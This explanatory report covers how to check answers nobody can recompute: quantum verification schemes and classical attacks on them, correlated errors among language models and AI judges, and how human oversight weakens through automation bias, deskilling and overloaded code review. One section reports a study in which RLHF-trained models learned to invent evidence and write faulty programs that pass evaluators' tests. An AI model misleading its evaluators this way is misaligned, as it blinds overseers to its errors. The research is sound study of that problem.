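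A classical algorithm has solved a published challenge circuit by extracting the secret hidden in it. The algorithm used the circuit to generate a set of equations, and about half the time the secret satisfied all of them. Solving the equations revealed the secret, which allowed a classical computer to fake the samples. According to *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor*, the attack is efficient for hundreds of qubits. Researchers have since changed the scheme to avoid the attack, and a five-qubit processor has passed the test. It is still not known whether anyone can plant a secret that is easy to check but hard to extract.

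*Peaked circuits*, which Scott Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang proposed in 2024, return one string far more often than any other. The verifier, who built the circuit, already knows that string and can check whether the quantum computer finds it. In *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025), Gharibyan and colleagues presented circuits with up to 56 qubits and 1,917 two-qubit gates. The largest had a peak probability of about 10% and took just under two hours on a Quantinuum processor. They estimated that a classical computer would need years, but did not claim that classical simulation was impossible.

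The circuit began as a short one that had a peak. Its designers then added a long block of gates followed by its inverse, which cancels it, and disguised the result by changing gates and shuffling qubits. Kremer and Dupuis (2026), in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, started from the middle, where the block meets its inverse, and worked outwards so that the gates cancelled. When the shuffling made their description of the circuit grow, they tried swapping neighbouring qubits and kept the swaps that shrank the description. They found the peak in 68 minutes on one GPU.

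Kremer and Dupuis argue that better disguises may not solve this problem, because the mirrored block that preserves the peak also makes the circuit easy to simulate. Their method wouldn't work on peaked circuits built in other ways, although *Classical simulation of peaked shallow quantum circuits* (2023) gives a fairly efficient algorithm for circuits with few layers. Kremer and Dupuis suggest using circuits whose peak is the answer to a hard problem, as in Shor's algorithm. The Quantinuum processor found the right string, which is still good evidence that the hardware worked, but the string no longer proves that a quantum computer produced it.

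### Three constructions from 2026

Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues replace ad hoc methods of disguising quantum circuits with a precisely defined *obfuscator*, a program that rewrites a quantum circuit without changing what it does. If two circuits of the same size do the same thing, no efficient program should be able to determine which of them the obfuscator started from.

In one simple test, the verifier secretly picks 0 or 1, obfuscates a trivial quantum circuit that outputs this bit, and sends it to the server. A quantum computer can run the circuit and return the bit. After obfuscation, the trivial circuit looks the same as one that performs a hard quantum computation with the same answer, so a classical program that could reliably read the bit could also answer every yes-or-no question in BQP. The test is secure if the obfuscator is secure and classical computers can't efficiently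 answer all those questions.

To check a real answer, the verifier mixes obfuscated trivial circuits with obfuscated copies of the customer's computation, and randomly flips some of the outputs. To change the answer without detection, the server would have to flip its replies to all the real copies and no others. If 10 of 20 circuits are real, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ones, so a guess almost always fails. The server learns only an upper limit on the size of the computation. In another version, the verifier publishes the acceptable replies in a scrambled form that is easy to compare with the server's reply but hard to unscramble, so anyone can do the check.

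This would be a very attractive solution, but nobody has built such an obfuscator from standard assumptions. Gheorghiu and colleagues outline a possible approach but do not prove it secure.

Yan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation*, proposes a scheme closer to what current hardware can run. The verifier starts with an easily simulated Clifford circuit and repeatedly replaces small overlapping patches with equivalent patches that use different gate settings. The result looks like a random circuit to the server, but the verifier knows the original and can quickly compute which strings it can produce. If only half of all strings are possible, an ideal quantum computer returns a possible string 100% of the time, while random guessing does so 50% of the time.

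Yan supports this with 12-qubit simulations, in which the gate settings looked nearly random and a standard circuit-simplifying program made little progress. There is no security proof, and Yan acknowledges that subtler patterns might remain. The peaked circuits also resisted every attack their designers tried. The score has another weakness, because a server could get 100% by finding one possible string and returning it every time.

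Gheorghiu's test reduces the number of layers in the quantum circuit. That number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the security level, so squaring the security level from 256 to 65,536 raises the double logarithm only from 3 to 4. The server runs one circuit, measures once and sends one reply, which the verifier checks with a trapdoor. Efficient classical programs pass at most about three times in four. Like the claw test, it detects a quantum computer but doesn't check a customer's answer.

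The proof relies on two non-standard assumptions. One strengthens a known consequence of LWE. The other is that whenever a classical program outputs a point near a point of a *lattice* (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), someone could recover that lattice point from the program's input and random choices. The test detects quantum computers by their ability to violate this second assumption.

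### Certified randomness

Certified randomness is for a customer who wants random bits that nobody could have known in advance, for instance to run a lottery. Liu and colleagues obtained such bits over the internet from Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 processor. They sent it random circuits and required one string for each, within 2.2 seconds on average. The Frontier supercomputer would need about 100 seconds to simulate each circuit. Even with four times Frontier's power, a cheater could reach a fidelity of only about 0.09 in the time allowed.

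The customer can take much longer to check the strings than the server had to produce them. Liu and colleagues used four supercomputers to score 1,522 of the 30,010 strings with linear cross-entropy benchmarking. The work was equivalent to about 42 hours on all of Frontier, and scoring every string would have taken 35 days. The score was 0.32, above the required 0.3. From that score they calculated that at least 1,297 strings must have come from a quantum computer, which certified 71,313 random bits out of the 1.68 million received.

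The calculation assumes that a cheater either runs each circuit honestly or simulates it with the best methods known. At the same level of confidence, the certified amount falls to zero if the cheater has six times Frontier's computing power. Liu and colleagues say that these limits rule out immediate use in production.

A second experiment shortened the time available for cheating. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), the customer sent each 64-qubit circuit layer by layer and revealed how to measure the qubits only at the end. Quantinuum's newer Helios processor replied about 30 milliseconds later, and its answers scored 0.586. A signal can't travel more than 4,500 km and back in that time, so a cheater would also have to be nearby. The Aurora supercomputer checked 11,961 samples.

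The exponential computation needed for scoring still limits the method to about sixty qubits. *Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate* (2026) notes that protocols based on LWE avoid this computation but require interaction and a secret trapdoor.

The table compares the methods. "Server only" means that the customer needs no quantum hardware.

| Method | Quantum hardware | Main assumption | Who can check | Overhead | Largest experiment |
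|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadev's protocol | Server only | LWE is hard for quantum computers | Trapdoor holder | A cryptographic function for every committed qubit | 11 qubits, in a related test |
| Hidden traps | Server and a small device for the customer | The customer's device works properly | Customer | Extra runs and a quantum link | A few qubits |
| Two separated devices | Two servers | The devices can't communicate | Anyone sure of the separation | Many test rounds | Pairs of entangled particles |
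| Secret string in a circuit | Server only | Nobody can extract the secret (false for the 2009 scheme) | Secret holder | Low | 5 qubits |
| Peaked circuits | Server only | Nobody can find the peak classically (false for the 2025 circuit) | Anyone who knows the peak | A longer circuit | 56 qubits |
| Circuit obfuscation | Server only | A secure obfuscator exists | Secret holder, or anyone in the public version | Unknown without a working obfuscator | None |
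| Clifford obfuscation | Server only | The disguise resists all classical attacks | Holder of the original circuit | Grows in proportion to circuit size | None |
| Very shallow test | Server only | Two non-standard lattice assumptions | Trapdoor holder | Many extra qubits | None |
| Certified randomness | Server only | Nobody can simulate the circuits in time | Anyone with a supercomputer | Days of supercomputer time | 64 qubits |

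### When an assumption fails

The recent case of HAWK shows how quickly a hardness assumption can weaken. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Its security rests on the *module lattice isomorphism problem*, a different problem from LWE. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes lattice isomorphism as recognising that two lattices have the same shape but are viewed differently. An attacker who finds the transformation between HAWK's two lattices obtains the signing key.

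The Hacker News (2026) reports that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make HAWK much easier to attack, but that their work did not yet threaten it. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the symmetry in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version published as a target for attacks, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended.

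HAWK had survived two years of expert review, though in May the US standards agency NIST still called its assumptions "relatively novel", according to a post in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its publication, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next morning.

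The attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't weaken Mahadev's protocol. LWE dates from 2005, and cryptographers have studied it far more than HAWK's problem. The attack is more of a concern for the 2026 constructions, which rest on less established assumptions than LWE. AI models can now search for attacks on these constructions at modest cost. This should expose weak assumptions sooner, but it also makes a few years without a successful attack less reassuring if few people have tried to find one.

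If someone found a fast quantum algorithm for LWE, a dishonest server could use it to find the claws in Mahadev's protocol, predict how the verifier would decode each reply, and pass with a wrong answer. The chance of catching an error (*d* in the illustrative cost formula) would drop towards zero against such a server, but the verifier would see nothing unusual, not even a change in the share of rejected answers. The protocol would still catch ordinary hardware faults, because a faulty machine doesn't solve LWE by accident.

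A server has to answer the verifier's questions during the protocol, so an attack on the protocol's cryptography discovered in 2030 can't change an answer that a verifier accepted in 2026. Encrypted messages don't have this protection, since an eavesdropper can record them today and read them once someone breaks the encryption. A third party who sees only a saved copy of the protocol's messages in 2030 isn't protected either, because by then someone could have forged them.

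## Checking by agreement between machines and against experiment

Many answers come with neither a certificate nor a protocol for checking them. The verifier can still give the question to a second solver or compare the answer with an experiment. If two solvers disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both answers may share the same error.

### One quantum computer checking another

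Menssen and colleagues explain that a second quantum computer can verify a nearly deterministic output. Single measurements are random, but an average over many, such as a material's magnetisation, comes out almost the same every time. If two processors each estimate a magnetisation with a statistical error of 0.01, their results should typically differ by about 0.014. Results of 0.62 and 0.63 therefore agree, while 0.62 and 0.70 do not.

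Two quantum processors can't be checked against each other by comparing single samples. For a deep random circuit on 64 qubits, two perfect processors would return the same string with a probability of about 2/2^64. If each returned a million strings, there would almost certainly be no match. A broken processor that returned uniformly random strings would match a perfect processor half as often as a second perfect processor would, and a verifier would need billions of strings from each machine to notice the difference.

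Experimenters can instead measure how similar the quantum states on two machines are. *Cross-Platform Verification of Intermediate Scale Quantum Devices* (2019) describes a method in which each machine prepares its state, applies the same randomly chosen operations as the other and measures its qubits. The experimenters repeat this many times with different operations, then use the correlations between the two sets of results to estimate how far the states overlap. The laboratories exchange only ordinary data, so the experiments can run at different times and places.

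This takes far less data than reconstructing either state in full. According to the review *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025), the number of samples grows as the larger of 1/ε² and √*d*/ε, where ε is the tolerated error and *d* is 2^*n* for *n* qubits. Full reconstruction needs on the order of *d*³ samples. Leaving out constant factors, ten qubits with an error of 0.05 need 640 samples, compared with about a billion for full reconstruction. But 50 qubits need about 670 million, so the method stops being practical at a few tens of qubits. *Cross-Platform Verification in Quantum Networks* (2022) shows that the resources would grow only linearly if a quantum link joined the two machines.

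*Cross-verification of independent quantum devices* (2019) instead compares circuits that differ in size and structure but have related outputs, so an error tied to one circuit's layout is less likely to go unnoticed. The table lists the main comparisons by year of publication.

| Year | Machines | What the experimenters compared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Five processors using four technologies | Outputs of 200 related circuits |
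| 2019 | One trapped-ion machine | A 10-qubit state with theory, and states prepared one after another |
| 2022 | Superconducting and trapped-ion machines | Quantum states, using random measurements |
| 2024 | Two superconducting processors | The operations that each carried out |
| 2025 | Two linked modules of three qubits each | Quantum states, using joint measurements |

The 10-qubit and six-qubit tests show that the comparison works, but they don't settle any answer that a laptop couldn't have checked.

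Two machines can also agree on a wrong answer because noise affects both in the same way. If the true magnetisation is 0.80 and noise halves the signal on both processors, they might give 0.40 and 0.41. Menssen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several inputs and several kinds of machine, as Qedma did when it repeated part of its magnet experiment on trapped ions. Nuclear magnetic resonance measurements could in principle check the quantity in Google's Quantum Echoes experiment without a quantum computer.

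### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two solvers answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of the questions (0.05 × 0.05). If the second solver repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 3%, twelve times as many.

| Result on 10,000 questions | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,300 |
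| They disagree | 950 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 300 |

An operator who doesn't know the right answers sees only how often the solvers agree. They agree 90.5% of the time with independent errors and 96% with repeated ones, so the weaker check looks more reassuring. Among the answers they agree on, 0.3% are wrong with independent errors and 3.1% with repeated ones. The first solver alone was wrong 5% of the time, so a second solver that repeats its errors helps only slightly. In the illustrative cost formula, *d*, the chance of catching an error, falls from 0.95 with independent errors to 0.4 with repeated ones.

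Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the chance that both solvers are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Repeating 60% of the errors, as in the example, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58 between the two solvers' errors. The solvers' individual error rates don't determine how often both are wrong. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both would be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 5% if the weaker solver also made all of the better solver's errors.

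Agreement between solvers is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two unrelated mistakes will hardly ever give the same wrong ten-digit number. But solvers can still agree on a wrong answer if their mistakes have a common cause, such as similar noise in two processors, the same training data behind two AI models, or a wrong formulation given to both.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

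Software engineers faced this problem long before AI models. In *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, which then ran on a million randomly generated tests. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. The students had tended to go wrong on the same difficult inputs.

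Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. They had advised using voting with care and allowing for shared errors when estimating a system's reliability, but had not concluded that voting is useless.

In other early experiments with the method, the specification was the main cause of faults shared by several versions. Using separate teams does not protect against this, just as a second optimiser would not have revealed the delivery company's missing capacity rule.

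Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company can now get ten versions of a program for very little money, but how much the extra versions improve reliability depends on whether AI models make different mistakes.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. (The 60% in the earlier example is instead the share of all the first solver's errors that the second repeats.) Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different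 companies. Upgrading both solvers therefore reduces errors but makes the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing their answers.

Models' errors can overlap more in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

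Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No router, vote or cascade that returns one of these models' answers could have scored above 94.8% on this set. Because 17 is a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also be due to faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, since a wrong key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

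In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models predicted the outcomes of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Even so, asking all three models was only slightly more informative than asking one.

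Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims, and that the models' accuracy mattered more than their family. The test used small classifiers to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

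Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The verifier asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In an invented example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim, so the test detects the error. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the verifier can't tell that they are wrong. A model that never contradicts itself would pass this test however many errors it made.

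### AI models as judges

A judge model rates another model's answer or chooses the better of two answers. Companies use such judges because they are much cheaper than people, and often combine several into a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

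The average correlation between two model judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human annotators share errors too, but their figure on the same measure was 5.8. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this task and better on two others. People disagreed on some of the questions, so a few of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings.

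Judges can also favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for others, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Shared mistakes can cause this even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style. Suppose a judge gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and another model gets 20 wrong, including 8 on which it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge marks those 8 as right and marks as wrong the 2 questions that only the other model answered correctly, so the model scores 86 instead of 80. A perfect model would score 90. Gorbett and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that judges prefer text they wrote themselves.

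Judging is hardest when there is no correct answer to compare with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher's preference on 60% of pairs, and the weakest on 41%. Guessing would score 50%.

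The estimated figure for human experts is 77%. Baig and colleagues calculated it from the scores of other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Where another researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, agreement was 83%. Before this selection, researchers' first opinions matched only 53% of the time, and discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%.

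Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

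Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance on this benchmark. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, none of them can yet replace an expert reviewer on this task.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, but nobody carried out the proposed research to check whether the experts were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. A model designs experiments for one of eight AI research problems, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the results determine the score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half as much computing for experiments. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because designing experiments for a set problem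 is a different skill from choosing which problem to study. But a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on TASTE wherever it disagreed with them, while TasteVal can show that it is better.

### Checking against experiment

An experiment can expose a wrong formulation that a second solver would miss because it uses the same one. If a simplified model of a crystal leaves out an important force, two quantum computers can agree on the model's properties and both be wrong about the real crystal. Measuring the crystal would reveal the discrepancy, but it would take further work to tell whether the error was in the model, the computation or the measurement.

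Checking predictions against observations can work well when results come quickly, as in weather forecasting. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather and predicts conditions several days ahead. Nobody can trace in detail how it reaches a forecast, but forecasters can compare each one with the actual weather within days. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. A model that issues a forecast every six hours produces 1,460 a year, each covering the whole globe. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so these forecasts are not independent tests, but there are enough of them to rank two models within months.

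Frequent results also make it possible to check probabilities. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on a single day. Over 100 unrelated days with that forecast, it should rain on 70, give or take 9. If it rains on only 50, the forecasts are too high.

The comparison has to use real observations. Developers often train and score AI weather models on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a conventional model to fill the gaps between observations. Where observations are sparse, an AI model can repeat the reconstruction's mistakes and still get a good score. Readings from weather stations not used in the reconstruction give a more independent test.

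Even a long record contains few rare events. A model's record may cover thousands of ordinary days but hardly any once-in-fifty-years storms, when an error would do the most damage.

Predictions about drugs take much longer to test. A laboratory can find out within weeks whether a molecule chosen by an AI model binds to its target, but showing that it slows a disease in patients takes clinical trials that last years. By the time the trials finish, the developers have probably replaced the model. Few candidates get that far, and even if 20 drugs chosen by a model all succeeded, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Companies also test mainly the molecules that the model recommends, so they rarely discover which of the rejected ones would have worked.

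A new battery material that is supposed to last fifteen years raises a similar problem. Engineers can test it faster by heating the battery, but they then have to assume that heat accelerates the same kinds of wear that occur in normal use. A material that fails is probably unsuitable, but one that passes may still wear out early in a way that heating doesn't reproduce.

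## What happens to human oversight when people cannot redo the work

People often have to act on an answer long before an experiment can test it. Until then, human oversight (people's practical ability to notice a wrong answer and stop others from acting on it) depends on how closely they can examine the answer itself. A certificate, such as a pair of factors, makes a complete check easy. Without one, oversight tends to weaken as answers become longer, more numerous or harder to follow.

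### From redoing the work to accepting the answer

Suppose an AI agent estimates how long an alloy will last inside a reactor. The table lists five ways an engineer could oversee the agent, from strictest to loosest. Each method lets through the same errors as the stricter ones above it, plus others.

| What the engineer does | Errors the engineer can no longer catch |
|---|---|
| Redoes the whole calculation, starting from the original question | Mistakes that the engineer also makes |
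| Reviews the agent's reasoning | Mistakes in steps too long to follow, and anything the agent left out of its account, such as discarded data |
| Spot-checks a few steps | Rare mistakes |
| Checks only the process, for example that the agent used approved software and ran the required tests | Wrong answers from a correctly followed procedure, such as one that started from the wrong formulation |
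| Accepts the answer | All of them, until the alloy fails |

Spot checks miss more than people might expect. If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong and the engineer checks 50 at random, they will miss all ten about 60% of the time. If the mistakes are all in steps that nobody can check, the engineer will always miss them.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The gap can grow because people lack the expertise, time or tools to oversee the work, or because an organisation has these but doesn't use them. A legal duty to oversee a system doesn't by itself give people the expertise, time or tools to do so.

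Counting an overseer's mistakes requires knowing the right answers, so most experiments on oversight use tasks with known answers. The studies of doctors, programmers and debate judges below are therefore only analogies for cases where nobody can recompute the answer. In these studies, people missed errors because they lacked time, expertise or attention, not because checking was impossible.

### Automation bias

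*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medical diagnosis. In the clearest experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

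| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The error rate was far higher than in real screening systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that even experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

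Overseers who rely on a machine to point out problems may also be worse at finding the ones it misses. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers working alone found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI system had missed. With the system's prompts, they found 39%.

Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's advice on three cases for half the physicians, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from AI or a human expert, so part of the problem is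 how people take advice in general.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to check, which is worrying when nobody can recompute the answer. Researchers interviewed in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. People who can't work out an answer may have no view of their own to compare with the AI's.

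People don't always defer to automated advice, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where physicians' notes looked much the same with and without the chatbot's help, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying its assessments. Medical Economics describes the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which people override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than their own judgement. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

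Either mistake can waste a good model. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. By contrast, AI support in a large Swedish screening trial raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Sánchez suggests that AI helped more in screening because people could check its output more easily. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a more accurate solver may do little for people who can't check its answers.

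### Answers trained to win approval

The experimenters deliberately introduced the errors in the suggestions shown to the radiologists, but a model can also learn to give wrong answers that people find convincing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how this training affects people's ability to catch errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

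Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after training, using 250 questions for each of two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

Training the model led evaluators to approve more of its answers but hardly made those answers more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. In the illustrative cost formula, the chance of catching an error (*d*) fell from 0.59 to 0.35, while the error rate (*e*) barely changed. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

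The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward imitated the evaluators realistically, even though it may seem to guarantee the result. The evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study, and the reward matched their verdicts almost as closely as they matched one another's.

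These were small models by current standards, so the figures don't show how often today's models mislead people. The evaluators were also short of time, and people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions. When nobody can check an answer, more time may not help, and people can rate the answer only on how convincing it looks.

### Skills that fade without practice

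An overseer who can redo the work today may lose that skill by leaving the work to a machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Endoscopists look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the centres introduced AI software that detects possible growths, the endoscopists still did some procedures without it.

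In the three months before they began using AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. A major concern for Zhou is that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. The later group did have a larger share of men, but that should have raised the detection rate, because men were more likely to have adenomas. The study also didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

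A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

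The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, while the Polish one included adenomas of any size. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed in Poland, so the drop may have been mostly in small growths. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI for some procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

When nobody can redo the whole calculation, people still need related skills, such as solving small cases and recognising an implausible result. Those skills could also fade, though neither study tested them.

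### When output grows faster than review

People who can check an answer may still not have time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product.

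By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

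Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period:

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

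The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the reversal rate can miss unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from AI developers. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain the group's low rate.

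AI also affects the reviews that people still do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. If the AI overlooks a faulty change, a reviewer who follows its priorities may never look at it, much like the breast-screening readers. Code is still easier to oversee than an answer nobody can recompute, because a company could hire more reviewers or run more tests.

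### Help from critics and debates

Researchers have tried to strengthen oversight by giving the overseer an AI assistant. The simplest kind is a *critic*, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that CriticGPT, an early critic, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes people checking GPT-4's answers with research guidance from GPT-4, and concludes that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know a system is usually right.

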